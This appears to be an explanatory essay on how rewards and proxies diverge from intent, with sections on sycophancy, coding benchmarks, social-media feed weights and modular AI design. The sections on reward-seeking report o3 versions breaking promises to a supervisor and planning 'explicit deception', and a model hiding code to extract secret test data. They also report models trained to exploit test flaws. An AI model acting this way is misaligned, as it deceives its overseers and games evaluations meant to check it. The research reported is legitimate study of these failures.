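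Of the wish, the specification and the behaviour, the specification was at fault. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the wish was already in writing, but the mixture of rewards did not give it enough weight. In its first statement, quoted in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

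*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments that support this concern about short-term approval. Participants preferred the flattering advice, but they also became less inclined to help others and more inclined to depend on the chatbot. A thumbs-up captures their approval but neither of these effects, and the increased dependence could even make usage figures look better.

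After the episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when user trials look good. This gives testers' judgement more weight relative to the results of user trials. The changes don't settle how much user feedback should influence training. OpenAI still considers that feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

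### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

A system can learn the wrong behaviour even when its developers choose exactly the right reward. For example, a video game character might be rewarded for collecting a coin that lies at the far right of every training level. Training can then produce a character that goes to the coin or one that simply runs to the right, and both earn the full reward. The difference appears only when somebody moves the coin and the second character runs past it to the end of the level. This failure is called misgeneralisation, and it happens here because running to the right coincided with collecting the coin during training.

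Throughout a language model's training, the intended behaviour coincides with what is approved by the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do what it expects the grader to reward. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research call the latter reward-seeking and devised a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

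Asking the model is unreliable, and so is stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test and act accordingly. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed instead. They made two copies of it and trained each on thousands of fabricated memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Neither set shows AI models following anyone's preference, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and computed a gap:

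gap = share using the style when the grader favours it − share using it when users favour it

If 70% of the first copy's programs use the style and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style for their sake.

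The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model being weakly trained, since it had leaned towards the grader to begin with.

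They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

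Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

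| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to regulators. The late version's 9% is the lowest figure in the table but the most worrying, because anyone who saw only those runs would think the model was honest, when its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

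Training that directly rewards cheating makes the tendency stronger. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so the percentages do not carry over to the public model. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. They concluded that the trend is not explained by later versions having learned the documents better or having more time to recall them while reasoning. The usual fix for misgeneralisation is to train on cases where the two goals require different behaviour, for example by moving the coin. This works badly here because a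 model that correctly predicts the grader also gets full marks on the new cases.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Developers often look for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader that was mentioned in neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning.

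Exploits are also harder to catch without the agent's written reasoning. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tested AI judges that look for exploits in records of coding agents' work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records, the judges caught 62% of the exploits with the agents' reasoning and 44% with only the commands and their results.

### A prompt is also a proxy

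The gap arises again each time someone uses a trained model. Belenky and colleagues point out that a task description, like a training reward, only partly specifies what the user wants. The easiest plan that satisfies the wording may be one the user would reject. A person who asks a coding agent to fix a bug probably also wants the rest of the program to keep working and the code to be easy for colleagues to read and change. The request mentions neither, just as the objective of the revenue-maximising recommender left out diversity and wellbeing.

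This gap is unusually easy to measure in coding because software projects have two standards for a change. Automated tests check whether the change does what it should, and then maintainers, the people responsible for the project, decide whether to accept it. Developers of AI systems prefer the tests because they are quick and can be reused for every new model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without further work.

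Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish such a submission, while the original tasks had taken their developers 1.3 hours on average. So the agent had done much of the work, but not all that the project needed. These were mature projects with high standards, and a throwaway script would not have needed as much.

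METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Developers had long treated the set as a standard measure of coding ability. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

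The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reported the models' results relative to this figure, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from the maintainers were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to solve the problem.

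Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and these tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution in one of them. Models may also have seen the problems during training, which is why OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark.

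Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, has tried to measure acceptability directly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks created by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Each maintainer turned their own standards into a list of criteria, some of them essential. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The prompts are deliberately short, about a third as long as those of a comparable benchmark, and leave the agent to infer the rest from the project's code and guidelines.

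One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and asks that the program use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would move. The maintainers had made correct use of the function an essential criterion, so this solution scored zero.

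When Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By early October the best score on the 100 hardest tasks was 54.6%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Solutions that fail an essential criterion score zero and none can score above 100%, so at least 54.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met all the essential criteria. The comparison with June is inexact because the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives no credit to agents that look up solutions online, and that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

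### Do better models simply infer what people want?

Some people argue that the problem will go away as systems become more capable, because a system clever enough to find a loophole should also be clever enough to see that nobody wants it to use the loophole. Dragan says that people often raise this objection, and grants that it has force. Around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards, because it could not know that the owner valued it. By 2024 a language model could easily tell that the owner would want to keep it.

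The coding results also support the objection. FrontierCode's prompts leave out a good deal, but the best agent now meets all of the maintainers' essential criteria on more than half of the hardest 100 tasks. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests did not measure. For ordinary requests, then, the gap between what users write and what they mean has narrowed and will probably narrow further.

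Dragan replies that a model can have information about what people want without being trained to act on it. Developers still train models on reward signals, which do not automatically include that information. Dragan thought that asking models directly what people would approve of was promising, but found their answers unstable in 2024. One model, asked about making people merely believe that they were happy, rejected the idea when it had to explain its answer but accepted it when it could only reply yes or no.

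The experiments with o3 give this reply stronger support. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then planned to promise the supervisor one thing and do another, and wrote, "This is explicit deception". The model had correctly inferred the intended behaviour but still acted against it. A better understanding of people would not have helped, and might also have made it better at predicting the grader.

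Newer models still have this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite a test that METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in 2026. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Good behaviour in a test is also becoming harder to interpret. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between a user and a grader in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. That could reflect concern for users or a correct guess about what the researchers hoped to see.

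Inference also has a limit that better models cannot remove, because the people whose wishes a system has to infer may disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. An agent that sees only a description of the problem cannot know which maintainer will review its work or how strict that person will be. A human contributor faces the same uncertainty but normally gets comments and a chance to revise, whereas METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback. This difference may explain part of the gap METR measured, and METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

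## Feeds that combine learned predictions with hand-set weights

A social media feed can have the faults of both learned and rule-based systems, because trained models predict how a user will respond to each post and a hand-written formula sets how much each response counts. The models can learn how likely a reply is from data that doesn't show whether a reply should count for more than a like.

### How a feed ranks posts

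Twitter, now called X, was the first major platform to publish its formula, in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the British liver score, explained it in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The current code has the same basic design, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). (xAI is the AI company that merged with X in 2025.) Each time a user opens the feed, the system does roughly the following:

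1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere on the platform.
2. A learned model estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set.
4. It adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.
5. Filters remove posts the user should not get, such as those from blocked accounts or those already seen.

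With *p* for a probability and *w* for a weight, a post's score is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Twitter's 2023 formula gave a like half the weight of a repost (0.5 versus 1), as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. According to Social Media Today, a reply had a weight of 13.5 on the same scale, or 75 if the post's author then engaged with the reply.

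Suppose the system is choosing between a friend's holiday photos and a post by a politician the user dislikes. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Friend's photos | Politician's post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.415 |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The user is far more likely to respond to the photos, but with the 2023 weights the politician's post ranks higher. The order changes when the weight on replies passes 5.5, although the predictions stay the same. The company could run an experiment to measure how each weight affects time spent, complaints or cancelled accounts. It would still have to choose which of those outcomes matters most, so the weight is a policy choice.

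X treats the weights as something it can revise at any time. Narayanan points out that the 2023 weights weren't in the published code. Twitter kept them separately because it adjusted them often, and it updated the published table soon after the release. In the May 2026 code, the weights are settings that engineers can change without installing new software, according to a walkthrough by the developer nisalrenuja (2026).

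X has also changed its predictions. The system it published in January 2026 estimates the chances of 15 actions, listed in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Two of them, blocking the author and reporting the post, carry negative weights. Another is lingering over a post, whose absence Narayanan had welcomed in 2023. He argued that counting such involuntary attention promotes trashy posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. A version of Grok, xAI's language model, now makes the predictions, and researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* think this makes the feed harder to understand.

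X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link to a post then counted 40 times as much as a like. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of each new release by a user, Mick, shows that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three intermediate values. A like has a weight of 0.708, so a 1% chance that the user will mark a post "not interested" now cancels a 79% chance of a like.

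A strong penalty of this kind gives users some control, because they can teach the system what they don't want. But even someone who knows every weight cannot work out how widely a post will spread, because that also depends on the predictions, the competing posts and how users react to it.

### Facebook's weights on comments and reactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the company put this into practice by giving a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were.

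The formula counted a furious argument under a news story as a very meaningful interaction. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because the formula now rewarded it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is another example of Kerr's folly, since the company hoped for conversation among friends but rewarded comments.

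In 2017, Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its data scientists later found that posts that attracted angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. According to The Washington Post, which also had the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

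### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A heavy weight on replies or comments would do little harm if people mostly responded to posts they were glad to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether people do. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

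In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

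The study included chronological tweets to separate the ranking's effect from people's own choice of whom to follow. But someone who follows a calm journalist and an angry one might really prefer the angry one. Asking people about each tweet tests whether they do. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
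| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets the ranking did worse than showing the latest ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Users' revealed and stated preferences therefore diverged, most clearly over politics.

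Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty. Tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in Twitter's ranking. Partisanship fell mostly because the feed dropped tweets by the other political side. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many on the other side as Twitter's ranking did.

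This part of the study was exploratory, and it could only reorder a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. A platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other side. The whole study also covered only a short period. Over the years, a ranking influences whom people follow and what they write, so Twitter's ranking had partly shaped even the chronological feed. The study may also overstate the lasting effect, because the short-term change in how people felt about their opponents may fade. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation.

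### Replies and users' values

People may judge a feed by their general values as well as by whether they want to see each tweet. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed.

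The researchers then measured which values became more common as X selected posts from the accounts a user followed. X was more likely to select posts that expressed tradition, security or obedience to rules, and less likely to select posts about caring or dependability. To compare these selections with what users wanted, the researchers correlated rankings of the 19 values. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

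| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all participants, the correlation between people's values and what the ranking amplified was −0.15. This is weak but negative, even though people had chosen to follow accounts whose posts broadly matched their values. A second, preregistered sample gave a similar result for Democrats (−0.20) and a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

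Epstein and colleagues suspect that the weight on replies leads the feed to show people posts they argue with. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post would then get more posts like it and argue with those too. These replies, which the feed itself prompted, would seem to confirm the model's predictions and lead it to predict still more replies.

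This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers recorded 961 usable interactions from 149 people, so the results on replies probably depend on about 65 replies. They took the factor of 27 from weights published more than a year before they collected the feeds, and X may have changed the weights in between. Republicans' replies fitted their values slightly, yet the ranking did not favour those values in the main sample, which suggests that replies are not the whole cause. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the data when it says that users engage more with posts they disagree with. The study found this tendency only in replies, and only among Democrats.

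The best support for the explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said the algorithm no longer favoured replies as it once had, and confirmed that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". In July 2026 X had therefore multiplied the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level, but did not explain how X measured it. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports a related change that month to the order of replies under a post.

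In the earlier example, a boost of this size would raise the score of the friend's photos from 0.255 to about 2.15 and leave the politician's post at 0.415. The formula had not distinguished chatting with a friend from shouting at a stranger, and X fixed this by adding a condition, as designers usually do when a rule lacks an exception. However, an angry post by a friend now gets the same boost.

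Authors who know that replies raise a post's score can write posts designed to attract them. In response, X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch for this is on. Like the organisers of the Traveller tournament, X has to keep changing its rules because participants keep studying them.

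### Letting users set the weights

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum of the values they express instead of clicks. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, and users, rather than the company, choose how much to promote or demote each value. For example, a user who gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1 will see a neighbour's appeal for a food bank above a boast about crushing a rival.

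The researchers tried this on people's own Twitter feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they derived the weights from a questionnaire. In the second, participants moved the controls themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the new and original rankings side by side, without labels, and had to say which followed their values.

They could tell the two apart, but less easily when they had combined many values, though the decline levelled off. This matters for the design of such controls because users can't correct a setting if they can't recognise its effect. The new feeds also differed greatly from the old ones. Across 188 of them, the average agreement in order was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). This means that a randomly chosen pair of posts appeared in the same order in both rankings about 53% of the time, compared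 with 50% by chance.

The experiments show that people can steer a feed by their values and can tell that they have done so. The experiments did not test whether people would still want that feed after a month, and the weights are again stated preferences, with their usual weaknesses.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A longer experiment tested feeds with a social aim. For Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, researchers submitted designs for better ranking algorithms, and a panel of experts chose among them. The team ran three winning designs and two of its own on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the American presidential election of 2024. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 people, or left them alone in the control group. The five designs were:

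- moving up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same, and also moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leaning.

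The main target was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five designs, an index of it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term American trend, a rise of about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

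The effect is small and barely statistically significant. Seven of the study's ten main outcomes showed no significant change, including mental wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But the effect might be larger if a platform made the same change for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it could not change what anybody posted.

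Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the challenges to stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced posts that participants valued.

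The design that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did best on balance. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experience. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 but worsened people's experience by 0.068.

A feed can therefore do a little good for society while being a little less pleasant to use. Less hostility between parties benefits even people who never open the app, while the user gets a duller or more irritating feed. Judged only by what users want, the added news was a small failure, even though it produced one of the largest reductions in polarisation.

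### Would such feeds become echo chambers?

Critics of feeds that follow users' stated wishes fear that people will ask to hear only from their own side. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed supports this concern, since it lost tweets from the other side but kept tweets attacking that side. Epstein told 404 Media that a "value echo chamber", in which everything a person sees fits the values they already hold, would be "a very scary and dark reality".

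Values are broader than party loyalties, though, and a user can give weight to ones that favour variety, such as tolerance or independent thought. Epstein speculates that many people, if asked calmly what they care about, would say they want to encounter different views, but has no data on this. Earlier research on Facebook found that, for racial and religious groups, ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own group than ranking by engagement did. Politics may be an exception because people favour their own side deliberately as well as by reflex.

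A small change to the formula may be enough to avoid the problem. Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one instead of choosing at random. Hostile tweets became much rarer, and people no longer saw more of their own side. This method put users' wishes first and applied a social aim only where users were indifferent. Users should lose almost nothing from it, unlike when a feed replaces posts they chose to follow.

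It is also uncertain how much harm echo chambers do. In an experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, Facebook showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and their polarisation did not measurably change. The objection is right that such a feed could narrow what people see, but the evidence that this would make them more hostile is weak. According to Milli and colleagues, the existing ranking mainly adds hostility, and that did make people think worse of their opponents, at least briefly.

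### Mistake or business interest?

If someone changes a platform's formula in users' favour and the business loses nothing, the platform had probably misjudged the old formula rather than been getting what it wanted from it.

There is good evidence that platforms have made mistakes in how they rank posts. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. X's managers decided that ragebait was a problem and changed the weight on replies without being ordered to by a regulator. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, most of the alternative feeds increased the time people spent on X. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing fewer hostile posts on Twitter did not reduce likes and shares. They also report that specialists from seven large platforms agreed that using users' survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to stay.

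The argument that business interests shape feed rankings starts with advertising. Most platforms earn more when people stay longer, and engagement ranking does keep them longer. The alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by seconds per person, but a company with billions of users would notice the loss. According to The Wall Street Journal, a 2020 internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg would not launch a proposed change against misinformation if it materially reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions. That measure had begun as a proxy for what was good for users, but the company was now protecting it even when doing so conflicted with their interests. Other terms in ranking formulas were never meant to serve users. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. This makes subscriptions more attractive, but whether an author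 subscribes doesn't indicate whether a post is worth reading.

Each explanation holds for different parts of the formula. Companies seem willing to remove a weight that angers users and earns no revenue, once someone has found it. They are much slower to act where users' interests conflict with revenue.

Some researchers hope to reduce that conflict by having companies measure success over a longer period. In 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, proposed that platforms design feeds for long-term user value, defined as what serves users over months and years by their own considered judgement. A company can estimate this by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old ranking for a year, then comparing it with users on the new ranking to see how many in each group are still active and what they say about the service. Under the model of a user with two selves, whether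 people return to a service is better evidence of its value than how long they stay on each visit.

Measuring results over a longer period also helps the company when bad ranking drives people away. Suppose users spend 30 minutes a day on a platform and 80% of them are still there after a year, which averages 24 minutes a day per original user. A more gripping feed raises the time to 33 minutes but lowers the share who stay to 70%, so the average falls to 23.1 minutes. A company that looked only at the first month would adopt the new feed, even though it reduces total use by the end of the year.

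If 75% stayed, however, the average would be 24.75 minutes, and the company would gain even though one user in twenty left because of the change. People also stay for reasons other than value, such as having friends there, needing the platform for work, or being unable to break the habit. Retention is therefore still a proxy for value, and it is weakest on platforms that are hard to leave. Correcting it would require surveys and measures of wellbeing, which a company has the least reason to weight heavily.

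Courts and regulators can give companies a reason to change their feeds. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Google's YouTube negligent in the design of their services. It awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. Both companies disputed the verdict.

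The Los Angeles case centred on features such as autoplay and endless feeds, partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A weight on replies is harder to challenge in court than a video that starts by itself, since the weight affects users only through the posts it selects. The Commission's approach covers more of the ranking, but a preliminary finding does not bind the company, which can respond before the Commission decides. The award to one plaintiff is trivial for Meta or Google, but thousands of similar claims could make addictive design expensive enough to affect how the companies set their weights.

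## Dividing a system into modules with their own objectives

X could reduce ragebait by changing one multiplier because its feed predicts replies in one step and decides how much they count in another. A module is a component with a defined role that engineers can specify, test and replace without rebuilding the rest of the system. Modules may make objectives easier to get right. Nobody can write down everything a good household robot should do, but "find the wet-floor signs in this picture" is a small enough task to define and test. If the robot drives across a freshly mopped floor, its makers can check whether the sign detector missed the sign or the route planner failed to account for it. Where a simple rule is enough, such as never entering a marked-off area, they can write it by hand and use learning only for the rest.

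### Splitting the work between learned and written parts

At a 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Harel, Marron and colleagues (2019), in *Labor Division with Movable Walls*, proposed a way of building such robots. They divide a system's goals between AI, by which they mean techniques such as machine learning, planning and search, and "executable specifications". An executable specification describes one aspect of the desired behaviour in a form that a computer can run directly. The proposal has five principles:

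1. State the goals so that software can check whether a test run met them.
2. When a run fails, describe in general terms the gap between what the system does and what it should do.
3. Close the gap with a new component made for it, instead of complicating an existing one.
4. Let each component work without knowing that the others exist.
5. Keep looking for AI components that written specifications could replace, at least in part.

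Suppose a robot that assists a patient at home steers around a wet-floor sign and onto the wet floor. Its engineers might conclude that it treats the sign as a small obstacle, when the sign marks a whole area as closed. They would add a component that detects such signs and reports them to the rest of the system. Later they could split that component in two, with a neural network to recognise the sign and written rules to work out the boundary of the closed area.

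Each component can request an event, wait for one or block one, but components never call one another. A coordinating program picks the next event from those that some component requests and none blocks. For example, a learned driving component may request "move forward" while a written rule blocks that event until the traffic light turns green. The block holds however strongly the learned component favours driving on. But the rule relies on another learned component to report the light's colour, and if that component misreads red as green, the rule allows the vehicle to move forward.

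Harel and colleagues presented this as a research idea. They could not yet say that a system built this way would be better than others, and they warned that dividing an AI component may not produce simpler parts.

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, measured some benefits and drawbacks of division. A compound AI system combines several models with ordinary software. It may, for example, send exact calculations to a calculator or filter every model's output through fixed safety rules. In three case studies, compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a single large model, while cutting delays by up to 60% and costs by up to 71%. Some of the savings arise because easy requests don't need an expensive model. A small, cheap model solved 78% of a set of school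 maths problems. These results give companies a commercial reason to use modules, but they do not show that modules serve users' wishes any better.

### When each part succeeds and the whole gets worse

Each module needs a local objective, which is the measure engineers use to build, train or judge it. Local objectives that seem sensible individually can still work against the purpose of the whole system.

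Suppose a language-learning app has two modules that can each send the user an evening notification. One reminds the user to practise, and the other reports how friends are doing. The user gets a value of 0 if neither sends anything, 5 if one does, and 4 if both do, because the second message interrupts more than it helps. The company rewards each module when the user opens its message. A message gets 0.5 opens on average if it arrives alone and 0.4 if the other module sends one too.

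| Messages sent | Value to the user | Opens per sender | Difference reward per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| One | 5 | 0.5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Two | 4 | 0.4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

Each module scores better by sending, whatever the other does, because a silent module gets no opens. Both therefore send, and the value to the user is 4 instead of 5. The difference reward, shown in the last column, prevents this. It is the value to the user with the module's message minus the value without it. When one module is already sending, the other would get −1 for sending too, so it stays silent.

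A local objective has local-global alignment if any output that scores better by it also makes the whole system's result better. Opens lack this property here, since the second message scores 0.4 but lowers the user's value by 1. Difference rewards have it by construction. Let *G*(*z*) be the value of everything the modules do together, and *G*(*z*₋ᵢ) the value with module *i*'s contribution removed. The module's difference reward is then

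*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

The second term leaves out module *i*, so the module's output cannot change it. If the other modules stay the same, any change in module *i*'s output therefore changes its reward and the total by the same amount.

The idea and the proof come from two NASA researchers, Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. They named the reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. Later work, such as *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses the term "difference rewards".

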